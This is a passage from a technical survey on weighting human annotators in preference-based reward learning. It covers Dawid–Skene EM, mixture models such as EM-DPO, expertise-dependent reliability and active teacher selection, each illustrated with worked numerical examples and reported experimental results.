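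| 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

EM gives the wrong answer here because that answer has the higher likelihood, not because EM is stuck at a poor local maximum. If the longer answer is always better, only the checker has made errors, 40 of them. If the checker is right, the other four people have all made the same 40 errors, which would be a series of coincidences under a model that assumes independence. With the best-fitting reliabilities, the labels are more than $10^{87}$ times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. More pairs of the same kind would increase that factor.

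Real annotators would sometimes notice a factual error, so the result would be less extreme, but it would still go in the same direction if most votes on the disputed pairs went to the longer answer. Adding a reward model probably makes the problem worse, because length is much easier for a network to learn than accuracy. Once the network has learned to reward length, the checker's labels contradict the current reward as well as the other annotators' labels.

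Dawid–Skene's estimated weights also do more harm here than equal weights would. With equal weights, the correct answer gets a fifth of the votes on each disputed pair, so the labels still contain some sign that accuracy matters, which Dawid–Skene removes.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, observes that reward models often show biases like this, giving more weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user than to features such as factual correctness. It names unreliable annotators as a major cause, since people may lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer, or may have cognitive biases.

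An audit of the annotators based on the same labels would wrongly flag the checker. *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (Yan, Rosales and colleagues, 2013) proposes scoring annotators by how surprising their labels are, given the item and everyone else's labels. The score is the sum of $-\log p$ over an annotator's labels, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the label they chose. In the final Dawid–Skene fit above, the checker averages 0.67 per label, close to the 0.69 that a coin-flipper would average, while the other four annotators score zero.

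#### Finding out who is right

Asking the same questions again would at least reveal that the fit is wrong. An annotator who slips at random on 40% of pairs would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time, while the checker would nearly always do so. Ten repeated questions are often enough to tell the two apart, since the annotator who slips at random would match at least nine earlier answers only 1.5% of the time. The repeated pairs should be easy, because even attentive people change their minds on ordinary pairs. But the four who prefer length are just as consistent as the checker, so repetition can show that the pool contains two different rules but not which rule is better.

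Trusted labels can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time judges five of the disputed pairs and sides with the checker on all five. The probability of this is 0.59 if the checker is right about those pairs and 0.00001 if the other annotators are. The five pairs must be disputed, because an expert's verdict on the other 60 would fit both explanations equally well. Even a developer who has never thought about length can find disputed pairs by looking for those where the weighted vote overrules a consistent annotator.

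These labels work far better for choosing between two candidate rewards than as fixed answers in EM. A developer could first sort the annotators into groups that vote alike, fit a reward to each group, and then use the expert's five verdicts to choose between the two rewards. The more obvious method is to fix the known answers in the E-step and let EM estimate the rest. With five known answers, the estimates for the four annotators drop only to about 0.95 and the checker's rises to 0.65, so the longer answer still wins the other 35 disputed pairs. Even 20 known answers would leave the remaining 20 disputed pairs wrong, because the model still assumes independent errors and treats each correction as an isolated mistake.

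### A minority that wants something else

The same 500 labels could have come from five competent people. Perhaps four of them want thorough answers and will tolerate some mistakes, while the fifth wants accuracy above all. Then nobody made an error, but EM will still give the fifth annotator a reliability of 0.60.

How unreliable a minority looks depends on how often its values conflict with the majority's on the pairs in the dataset. Imagine two groups whose members never make mistakes, and let the reward gaps of the two groups follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. They then agree on a pair with probability

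$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 between the majority's and minority's rewards gives 86% agreement, 0.5 gives 67%, and 0 gives 50%. If the majority's reward becomes the standard, the method will assign the minority roughly these reliabilities. At a correlation of −0.5, agreement is 33%, and a method that can reverse bad labels will count the minority's votes in favour of the options they voted against, which is arguably worse than ignoring them.

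#### A hopping robot with two audiences

Chhan and colleagues tested whether the spectral weights in Crowd-PrefRL could reveal such a minority. They simulated 15 users judging clips of a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven preferred clips where it moved forward faster, and four preferred clips where it jumped higher. The clips came from a policy trained on the average of the two rewards.

After 25,000 training steps, a threshold near zero separated the weights of the two groups. After 100,000 steps, the groups were no longer separable by weight. By then the robot had learned to do both things, so its good clips were good by either standard and the users had stopped disagreeing. In the formula above, $\rho$ had risen from slightly below zero to a high positive value.

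The simulated users did not change between the two tests. Yet a developer estimating their reliability would have marked four of them as poor annotators at the first stage and found nothing wrong with those four at the second. Carrying reliability estimates from one stage of training to the next is therefore risky. A minority that has disappeared from the weights may also still want something different from everyone else, and the disagreement could return if the policy changed again.

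Chhan and colleagues simulated 150 users, 110 in one group and 40 in the other, and let an algorithm choose the number of clusters. It found two at the first stage and one at the second. They then combined the labels within each of the two clusters, and the combined labels were wrong on about 1% of pairs for the minority and on none for the majority. The result is encouraging for sorting people before estimating their skill, but every user had to answer every question, and the two groups had clearly different preferences.

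#### One score for everybody

If a developer doesn't separate the groups, the pooled votes may not correspond to any reward. For example, three annotators might have firm rankings of A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this pattern in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show the limits of a single score. The log-odds of each vote are $\log 2$, so they add up to about 2.1 around the cycle, whereas reward gaps around any cycle must add up to zero.

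The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. Every annotator then appears to be judging three tied answers, so their labels provide no evidence about their skill, even though each annotator is perfectly consistent.

A larger network can't fix this. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts, one from failing to distinguish answers that people do distinguish, and one from disagreements between people that no single score can express. A network with richer features reduces the first part but can expose more of the second. The lowest achievable total error never rises, because the richer network can always reproduce the rewards of a simpler one.

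#### Why two options can hide the groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each person has their own weights. They find that if each person compares only one pair of options, the comparisons may reveal nothing about whether the population contains several types of people.

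Their proof needs only two types with exactly opposite weights, in equal numbers. Suppose the first type gives rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to a long, a medium and a short answer, and the second type gives −2, 0 and 2. The first type picks the long answer over the medium one 88% of the time, and the second type does so 12% of the time. The overall vote is 50–50 on this pair and on every other pair. Annotators who flip coins would produce the same data, so strong but opposing preferences look the same as a complete lack of skill.

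Showing all three answers at once and asking for the best one distinguishes a mix of the two types from coin-flippers. The first type chooses the long, medium and short answers 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the second type does the reverse. Together they choose the long and short answers 44% of the time each and the medium answer 12% of the time, while coin-flippers would choose each answer a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary enough and are independent of who is answering, and that the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails.

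Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that two-option comparisons are fundamentally insufficient "regardless of dataset size". That is too strong if people answer more than one question and the dataset records who they are. In the example, a person who compares a long answer with a medium one on two occasions picks the same length both times with probability $0.88^2+0.12^2$, or 79%, compared with 50% for a coin-flipper. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that enough varied comparisons from one person determine that person's weights. They object that the number needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has many. Sorting people into a few types should need far fewer answers than estimating a full set of weights for each person.

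#### Estimating types instead of reliabilities

Their algorithm, EM-DPO, does this sorting. Its latent variable is the type of each annotator, whereas RE-PO's is the correctness of each label. The E-step computes the probability that annotator $k$ belongs to type $t$:

$$\gamma_{kt} = \frac{\pi_t\prod_i P_t(\text{choice}_i)}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_i P_{t'}(\text{choice}_i)},$$

where the products run over that annotator's choices, $\pi_t$ is the share of type $t$ in the population, and $P_t$ is the probability according to the language model for that type. The M-step updates the shares and trains one language model per type with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by $\gamma_{kt}$. The evidence builds up quickly. If there are two equally common types, and one model gives each of an annotator's five choices a probability of 0.7 while the other gives each 0.4, the annotator belongs to the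 first type with probability 0.94.

Chidambaram and colleagues used simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, to test the advantage of three options. Each simulated user made one choice. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each personality.

| Method | First of the opposites | Second of the opposites | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 53% | 51% | 67% |
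| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained with known personalities | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Offering three options helps when people have opposite preferences, as the theory predicts, but leaves most of the possible gain unrealized. A single choice per person gives very little evidence about that person, even when it would be enough with an unlimited number of people.

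In another test, simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions, with answers based on real polling data. Averaged over the countries, accuracy was 73.5% with EM-DPO, 73.0% with one model for everybody and 74.0% with known nationalities. Even knowing the nationalities added only one percentage point, presumably because people in the four countries give the same answer to many of the questions.

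A mixture model like this is the natural way to handle differing values, because it doesn't force a consistent minority to look careless. But it can also mistake a shared error for a difference in values. Given the labels from the first example, it would find one group that likes length and another that likes accuracy, and treat both as legitimate tastes. Comparisons alone can't show whether a group is mistaken or merely different, so someone has to decide. Trusted labels can settle questions of fact, but on questions of taste they only record whose taste the developer has chosen to trust.

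If the groups are legitimate, the developer still has to combine them. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a model that minimises the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own model. In the polling test, their approximation reduced the largest regret to 1.73, from 3.18 with one ordinary DPO model. Combining groups this way is a decision about fairness between them and uses no estimate of anyone's skill.

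### Specialists

A doctor may be an excellent judge of medical answers and an ordinary judge of legal ones. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, were early to let an annotator's reliability depend on the item. The longer 2013 version gives each annotator a logistic function of the item's features $x$:

$$\eta_k(x) = \sigma(w_k\cdot x+c_k),$$

where $w_k$ describes how the annotator's skill varies with the features and $c_k$ sets its general level. A classifier predicts the right label from the same features, and EM estimates everything together. The M-step has no exact solution, so an optimiser carries it out numerically.

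Applying this to comparisons, with $x$ describing the question, changes only the weights in Dawid–Skene's weighted vote. Annotator $k$'s weight, $\log(\eta_k/(1-\eta_k))$, is now $w_k\cdot x+c_k$, so it varies from question to question. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each have a reliability of 0.9 in their own field and 0.6 in the other's. If they judge equally many questions in both fields, a model with one number per person gives each of them 0.75, and every disagreement between them is a tie. A model that accounts for the field gives the doctor a weight of 2.20 on medical questions and the lawyer 0.41, so when they disagree on one, the doctor's choice is better with probability 0.86.

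#### Tests with simulated and real specialists

Yan and colleagues tested their model on four standard datasets with simulated specialists. They divided each dataset into five clusters of similar items and created five annotators, each always right on a different cluster and right on 65% of items elsewhere. A majority vote would be correct on 87% of items, and following each item's specialist would be correct on all of them, so knowing who specialised in what could improve accuracy a lot.

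Without any true labels, the classifier's AUC (the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, clearly above the baselines that ignored specialisation. Giving the algorithm the true labels for a fifth of the training items changed the AUC only slightly, by between −0.03 and about +0.01.

Yan and colleagues tested the model on labels from five cardiologists, who had judged whether parts of the heart moved normally in ultrasound recordings of 220 patients. They used the fitted model to pick the best cardiologist for each case and trained a classifier on that person's labels. It beat a classifier trained on labels from a randomly chosen cardiologist. But there was no independent diagnosis, so they took the majority vote as the truth, and a cardiologist who saw something the other four missed would have counted as wrong. The test therefore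 shows only that the model can predict which cardiologists will agree with the majority on which cases.

Their breast cancer data are better evidence, because a biopsy had established the truth in each of 75 cases. Three radiologists had labelled the images, and without biopsy results the model reached an AUC of 0.82, better than a majority vote or any single radiologist. With biopsy results for a fifth of the training cases, it reached 0.88, a much larger gain than on the simulated data. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small dataset, and possibly the radiologists' accuracy, explain the larger gain. Shared errors could also explain it. All three radiologists may misread the same image, and only a biopsy would reveal the mistake, whereas the simulated annotators made their mistakes independently. With so few cases, the difference could also be chance.

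#### What the extra flexibility costs

If reliabilities and rewards can both vary freely between medical and legal questions, each field has its own sign ambiguity. A developer can reverse all the medical rewards and reliabilities, and leave the legal ones alone, without changing the fit. Each field then needs its own reliable majority. Four laypeople who share a medical misconception will outvote one doctor on the medical questions, however good the pool is overall.

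In the five-annotator example, a flexible model could penalize the checker even more than Dawid–Skene did. If its features indicate whether the longer answer contains an error, the model can fit every label by giving the checker a reliability of 1 where the longer answer is correct and 0 where it isn't. A reliability of 0 means that the checker always picks the worse answer, so the model counts each of the checker's votes on the disputed pairs as further support for the longer answer.

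Estimating reliability separately for each topic also leaves much less data for each estimate. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.8 makes 184 comparisons, the average per annotator in MultiPref, and the right answers are known, the standard error of the estimated reliability is about 0.03. If those comparisons are spread evenly over ten topics, the standard error for each topic is about 0.09, which is too large to distinguish most specialists from generalists. One remedy is to pull each topic's estimate towards the annotator's overall average until there is clear evidence that their reliability on that topic differs.

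Estimating skill by topic is a reasonable compromise between giving each annotator a single skill score and letting skill vary freely from question to question. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes models that estimate expertise for each combination of annotator and topic, and one in which annotators improve over time. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) represent images as points in an abstract space and give each annotator separate values for competence, expertise and bias. Their model can therefore find groups of annotators and separate an annotator's bias towards one label from their ability to tell the labels apart.

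All of these models need overlap between specialists. If only doctors judge medical questions and only lawyers judge legal ones, the labels contain no evidence that either group is better in its own field. Sending a modest share of each group's questions to the other would provide some evidence. If the judgments are independent and neither group is guessing, three annotators per field are enough in principle, as in the earlier calculation from agreement rates.

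#### Choosing the right person to ask

A developer who knew each annotator's speciality would do better to ask the right person in the first place. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, measured how much this could help. They simulated four teachers, each with a centre of expertise, whose sensitivity $\beta_k$ falls as the pair of clips gets further from that centre. Some pairs are far from every centre, for instance when the two clips belong to different teachers' areas, so no teacher judges them well.

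They trained policies on these teachers' answers with PEBBLE, which treats all labels alike. On a task where a two-legged figure walks, the average score was 259 when a random teacher judged each pair and 890 when the most sensitive teacher for that pair did. On a task where a cart balances a pole, the score rose from 396 to 756 with the same change, though results varied widely between the five runs. Choosing pairs of similar clips, which avoids questions outside everyone's expertise, raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because similar clips are often uninformative. Combining similarity with the reward model's uncertainty gave 939 for walking and 794 for balancing.

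These gains are an upper limit, because the simulation gave the algorithm each teacher's true sensitivity, so it didn't have to estimate it from comparisons. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's preliminary attempts suggested that estimating it would be hard. They propose either looking at how much a teacher's answers vary between similar questions or training a network to predict expertise alongside the reward. The first method favors consistency, so a teacher with a firm misconception would score highly. The second has the problems of flexible reliabilities described above.

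Freedman et al. (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, went on to study algorithms that decide when to ask for feedback and whom to ask. Their approach outperformed the baselines on problems based on recommending papers and testing COVID-19 vaccines. Choosing questions has an advantage over reweighting a finished dataset, because the algorithm can use some of its questions to learn about the teachers.

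#### Reliability without a track record

The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgment. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more value to characteristics such as factuality than models from existing methods did.

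Deep Crowd-BT also predicts a reliability for each label, but it learns those predictions from the labels. If nearly everyone prefers longer answers, it will predict high reliability for people who choose longer answers. An expected reliability can correct a shared bias only if it comes from something other than the labels. For example, a developer might know that annotators had two minutes per comparison and that checking a technical answer takes ten. This information about the questions can help even if the developer knows nothing about any particular annotator's skill.

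## How the weights change the learned reward

A reliability score can come from outside knowledge, a prior or the comparisons themselves. Methods that start from the same score can still learn quite different rewards, depending on how they use it in fitting.

### One label against the current reward

Suppose the current reward is 2 higher for answer A than for answer B, and an annotator picks B. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, which is −2 here. The slope of the label's log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ measures how strongly the label pulls the reward towards B. This slope is 0.88 with equal weights and 0.37 in the sensitivity model with $\beta = 0.5$.

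In the reliability model with $\eta = 0.8$, the label has probability $P = \eta\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\Delta) = 0.272$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\log P = \frac{(2\eta-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{P} = \frac{0.6\times0.105}{0.272} = 0.23.$$

If A really is better by 2, both of these weak annotators pick A 73% of the time. The table also shows the pull of those picks and the average push on A's lead across all of such an annotator's labels.

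| Method | Pull of a pick for B | Pull of a pick for A | Average push on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Equal weights, loss multiplied by 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Reliability model, η = 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sensitivity model, β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0 |

The last column matters most. Under the two annotator models, the pushes cancel and the lead stays at its correct value of 2. Under equal weights, the annotator's errors keep pushing the lead down until it reaches 0.99, the gap at which plain Bradley–Terry predicts 73%. Multiplying the loss by 0.6 weakens the push, but the lead still ends at 0.99 if nobody else has judged the pair.

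Scaling an annotator's loss is different from modelling their errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scaling the loss by a score for how consistent each annotator's answers are over time and under changes of framing and order. This reduces a weak annotator's influence relative to other people who judged the same or similar pairs, but it doesn't correct what that annotator's labels imply about the size of the reward gap between two responses.

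Soft relabelling corrects it. RE-PO would treat the pick for B as 0.35 of a vote for B and 0.65 of a vote for A, which gives a pull of $0.35-0.12 = 0.23$, the same as the reliability model's slope. Filtering sets the pull to zero for some annotators and leaves it at full strength for the rest. Inversion reverses its sign. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.2, the pull of a pick for B is −0.09, so the pick slightly increases A's lead.

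*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) puts most of these operations on one scale. It uses the reliability formula, but replaces each annotator's reliability with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for each label. A weight of 1 keeps the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it.

### What equal weighting does to the scale

When annotators receive pairs at random, the pooled votes depend only on their average reliability. With an average of 0.8, unlimited labels on a single pair would give these gaps under plain Bradley–Terry:

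| True gap | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gap | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 |

The better answer still gets the higher reward on every pair, but large reward gaps shrink more than small ones. No learned gap can exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39, because even on the easiest pairs the better answer gets only 80% of the votes. A disastrous answer therefore gets a reward only slightly lower than a bad one.

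The uneven shrinkage can also change the order of answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is better than C by 4 and B is better than C by 3. Annotators compare A with C directly, but they link B to C only by comparing B with D and D with C, at gaps of 1.5 each. The fit puts A ahead of C by 1.32 and B ahead of C by about 1.6 ($0.80+0.80$), so it ranks B above A, although A is better by 1. A reward model that shares information between many pairs will usually make a smaller error, but it will tend to err in the same direction.

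If every reward gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could easily compensate. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\gamma$, the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference, so a developer who tunes $\gamma$ by looking at the finished model's answers would correct for the shrinkage without knowing it.

No single $\gamma$ works when weak annotators concentrate on some topics. Suppose annotators have a reliability of 0.95 on legal answers and 0.6 on medical ones. An error with a true reward gap of 2 gets a learned gap of 1.68 on legal questions and 0.31 on medical ones. A medical error twice as serious, with a true gap of 4, gets a learned gap of 0.39. In training, the language model would gain over four times as much reward from fixing the legal error as from fixing the more serious medical one.

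If only weak annotators judge medical answers, multiplying all their losses by the same number doesn't change the best-fitting reward gaps between those answers, so scaling can't repair them. The reliability model can restore the gaps if its estimates of 0.95 and 0.6 are right. Estimating those values requires some overlap in what the two groups judge, or a reward function that connects their topics.

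### When weights save labels and when they correct errors

Random assignment distorts the learned reward much less when the rewards being compared are close. All small gaps shrink by nearly the same factor, so equal weights recover the right order and proportions. Weighting still reduces the variance of the estimate because good labels count for more.

The size of this benefit follows from a short calculation. Code a pick for A as +1 and a pick for B as −1. For a small gap, annotator $k$'s average pick is $c_k\Delta/2$, where $c_k = 2\eta_k-1$, and its variance is close to 1 for everybody. If annotator $k$'s label gets weight $w_k$, the labels together carry as much information about the gap as

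$$\frac{\big(\sum_k w_kc_k\big)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

labels from perfect annotators. The best weights are proportional to $c_k$. The table applies the formula to 100 labels, half from each of two kinds of annotator, with an average reliability of 0.8 in every row.

| Reliabilities | Equal weights | Better half only | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 36 | 50 | 52 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 36 | 32 | 40 |
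| 0.8 and 0.8 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

Filtering is nearly as good as the best weighting when half the annotators barely beat chance, but worse than doing nothing when the weaker half is reasonably competent. The situation in the second row may explain why excluding annotators with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In that row, even knowing everyone's reliability perfectly helps only as much as having 11% more labels.

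Unequal weights also reduce precision when all labels are equally good. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, $(\sum w_k)^2/\sum w_k^2$, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. It is 69 for 50 weights of 1 and 50 of 0.2, the best weighting for the first row. These weights extract 44% more information than equal ones if the annotators really differ that much, but they waste the equivalent of 31% of the labels if the annotators are all alike and the differences in weight are noise.

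Other errors don't average out, so correcting the reward matters more than precision. Reversed annotators can outvote careless but aligned ones, weak annotators can cluster on one topic, and large gaps can hit the ceiling of 1.39. In these cases, more labels under equal weights would only make the wrong reward more precise. A less biased reward is worth a smaller effective sample, as long as the estimated reliabilities are roughly right.

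### Reliabilities estimated from a few labels

Estimated weights are noisier than true ones. In the pool with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the labels provide as much information as 36 perfect labels with equal weights and 40 with true weights. The table shows the average information from 100 new labels when the developer estimates each annotator's reliability from a number of earlier labels whose correctness is known, which is an easier case than usual.

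| Earlier labels per annotator | Weights from raw estimates | Weights from shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| 20 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| 184 | 39.7 | 39.7 |

Weighting annotators by their raw estimates does worse than weighting them equally when each person has ten labels, and only matches it at about 14. Shrinkage fixes this by moving each estimate part of the way towards the pool average, and further when there is less evidence.

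The imaginary labels of a Beta prior have this effect. The table uses 12 correct and three incorrect imaginary labels, which barely change the estimate for an annotator with 184 real labels. The right number depends on how much annotators differ. A developer can estimate this variation from the whole pool, even when no single annotator has many labels.

The value that the estimates shrink towards also matters. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, the zero-centred prior on sensitivity has a standard deviation of 1 and the rewards have a root-mean-square of 1, so two items typically differ by about 1.4. Suppose the current reward favours A over B by that much, and an annotator's only label prefers B. With the rewards held fixed, the best-fitting sensitivity is −0.48, so the algorithm treats the annotator as reversed and counts the vote for B as a vote for A. If the label had preferred A, the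 sensitivity would be +0.48. Either way, the label reinforces the current ranking of the two items.

This may partly explain why BoRaEM did worse than equal weighting on sparse data without adversaries. A prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give the same annotator a sensitivity of 0.74 after a contradiction and 1.06 after an agreement. With little data, the method would then behave almost like plain Bradley–Terry. It would also be slower to identify annotators who really are reversed, so a developer who expects many of them might prefer the prior centred on zero.

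### The reward model as its own examiner

The earlier labels in that calculation had known answers. In joint estimation, the answers come from the reward model, which is trained partly on labels from the annotator being evaluated.

Even with a simple majority vote, grading annotators against a result that includes their own votes can overstate their accuracy. Suppose two annotators with 80% accuracy and one who guesses label every pair, and all three are graded against the majority. The guesser disagrees with the majority only when both others vote the opposite way, which happens on 34% of pairs. The guesser's measured accuracy is therefore 66% instead of the true 50%, because the guesser's own vote helped choose the winner.

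The weights also affect the reward: when a label loses weight, the next fit contradicts it more strongly, which lowers its weight further. Luo and colleagues point out that down-weighting makes each new fit's gaps larger, so a fixed threshold for suspicion flags a growing share of the labels. They therefore divide all the gaps by a robust estimate of their spread before computing the weights. This keeps the growth in scale from flagging more labels, but a label that contradicts a mistaken reward is still treated as suspect.

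A cleaner precaution is to grade each annotator on labels that the reward model hasn't trained on. A developer could split the comparisons into five parts, fit the reward to four, compute the reliabilities on the fifth, and rotate. RE-PO has some of this protection because it passes through the data only once. Held-out grading keeps annotators' own votes from inflating their reliability estimates, but a bias that most of the pool shares will still inflate them.

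Grading annotators rather than single labels also helps, because one label carries so little information. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be faithful or flipped, the best guess about which it is will be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$, even when the true reward is known. At a reward gap of $|\Delta| = 2$, that is 12%. If ten such labels come from one person who is either always faithful or always reversed, the error falls to about 0.2%. Real annotators are less consistent than that, but a developer who doesn't record who made each label can't combine one person's labels to reduce the error.

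### Equal weights, estimated weights and corrected labels

The most direct test of weighting would be to fit the same reward with equal, estimated and true weights and compare the results. Cai and Li did this for filtering. When the two models differed in strength, filtering by estimated attentiveness produced roughly half to two-thirds of the gain from filtering by true attentiveness. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test for weights on single labels. In several settings, they simulated preferences from a reward that is a weighted sum of known features and flipped up to 40% of the labels at random. They then compared the fits with a fit to the same labels with every flip undone.

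| Fit | Error in the reward | Error in direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.632 | 0.383 |
| One flip rate for all labels | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| An estimated weight for each label | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| All flips undone | 0.162 | 0.150 |

The first error is the distance between the learned and true feature weights, divided by the length of the true ones. The second is the angle between them, which ignores scale. Estimated annotator weights cut the distance error by 40% but barely change the angle. Using a single flip rate for everybody achieves most of that reduction but doesn't improve the angle at all. With random flips, most of the gain therefore comes from undoing the compression, which a developer could often do by adjusting $\gamma$.

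The weights did improve the direction when only easy pairs, those with gaps of at least 3.5, had flipped labels. The error in direction fell from 0.150 with equal weights to 0.092, close to the 0.078 obtained with all flips undone. The method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. Under equal weights, a wrong label on an easy pair has a pull of nearly 1, so removing a few of them makes a large difference. When no labels were flipped, the estimated weights did slightly worse than equal weights, with an error of 0.178 against 0.162.

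Luo and colleagues tuned each of these methods on clean validation data, so every method used information from outside its training data. They also did not directly test weights for annotators, which could do better by pooling each person's labels.

Their language-model experiment raises doubt about the weights' effect in practice. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons with up to 30% of the labels flipped, and measured win rates against the same model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels.

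| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Estimated weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |

Luo and colleagues compared their method with PLC-DPO, which gives each pair's reversed label some weight, set by a fixed formula. They found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, while 26% to 51% of their method's correction fell on them. Yet the two methods won equally often, and both beat plain DPO even when no labels had been flipped. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Both methods may help mainly by preventing the model from fitting any label too closely, which would also explain why RE-PO gained so much with a single virtual annotator.

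Selecting fewer labels can also help when one annotator made them all, so that differences in skill between annotators play no part. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labels comparisons for training a larger one. For one pair of models, training on the 30% of labels with the highest confidence gave an average "gold reward accuracy" of 70.0, compared with 66.7 for all the small model's labels and 65.7 for human labels. Confident labels probably come from easier pairs, where the small model is more often right.

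Weights can also reflect relevance to a target dataset rather than annotator skill. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data for Bradley–Terry reward models to suit particular target datasets. An excellent annotator of legal answers might deserve little weight if the target is medical. A developer who chooses weights this way needs trusted data for the target.

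### Why a less sensitive annotator can tell you more

In all these schemes, a better annotator gets at least as much weight as a worse one. But when a developer can choose whom to ask next, the best annotator is not always the best choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), which uses the sensitivity model and calls $\beta$ rationality, found that a less rational teacher's answer is sometimes more informative.

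The reason is that errors reveal the size of a gap. Suppose A is better than B by 2. A teacher with a sensitivity of 4 picks A 99.97% of the time, so 100 answers will almost certainly all be for A. A gap of 20 would produce the same record, and even a gap of 1 would do so in one case out of six. A teacher with a sensitivity of 0.5 picks A about 73 times, and from that the developer can calculate the gap:

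$$\Delta = \frac{\log(73/27)}{0.5} = 2.0.$$

The information formula $\beta^2P(1-P)$ gives the same result in general. At a gap of 6, a label from a teacher with sensitivity 0.5 carries 4.6 times as much information about the size of the gap as one from a teacher with sensitivity 1. At a gap of 0.5, it carries about a quarter as much. For a given gap, a label is most informative when $\beta = 2.4/|\Delta|$, where the teacher is right 92% of the time.

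Whether an annotator who makes more mistakes can be more informative depends on the kind of mistake. In the reliability model, a less reliable annotator is never more informative, because a developer could produce equally unreliable labels by flipping some of a perfect annotator's labels at random, which can't add information about the reward. Mistakes are useful only if they become rarer as the reward gap between the two options grows, so slips and misread instructions don't make an annotator's labels more informative.

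Barnett and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. It keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and, before each question, calculates which teacher's answer should reduce the expected error most. They tested it on a simulated task of recommending restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suit vegans, with 21 teachers whose sensitivities ranged from 0 to 4. Each of the 100 runs used 100 random questions. Choosing teachers this way gave a more accurate estimate of the reward than always asking the most sensitive teacher, asking a random one, or always asking one with a sensitivity of 1. The algorithm started with very sensitive teachers, who quickly show which option is better, and moved to less sensitive ones as the order of the options became clear but the sizes of the gaps between them remained uncertain.

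The algorithm was given every teacher's sensitivity in advance. When sensitivities are estimated instead, the scale ambiguity means that only the relative sizes of reward gaps can be determined. For example, if the same teacher picks the better option 73% of the time on one pair and 88% on another, the second gap is twice the first, whatever the teacher's sensitivity.

#### Choosing whom to ask

Relative sizes matter when a system must choose between uncertain outcomes. Freedman et al. give the example of recommending conferences to a student. Each conference offers a different mix of applied papers, benchmarks and theory. Knowing that the student prefers applied papers may not settle which conference is best, because the answer can depend on how strong the preference is.

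In their framework, the system can either recommend a conference, which earns a reward it can't see, or spend the turn asking a professor to compare two kinds of paper. Their algorithm, active teacher selection, plans several steps ahead to decide when a question is worth a turn and whom to ask. They ran it 25 times on each of 20 tasks, for 1,000 steps per run. When it could choose the professor, it earned more reward and estimated the values of the papers much more accurately than when the professor was chosen at random. With random professors, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

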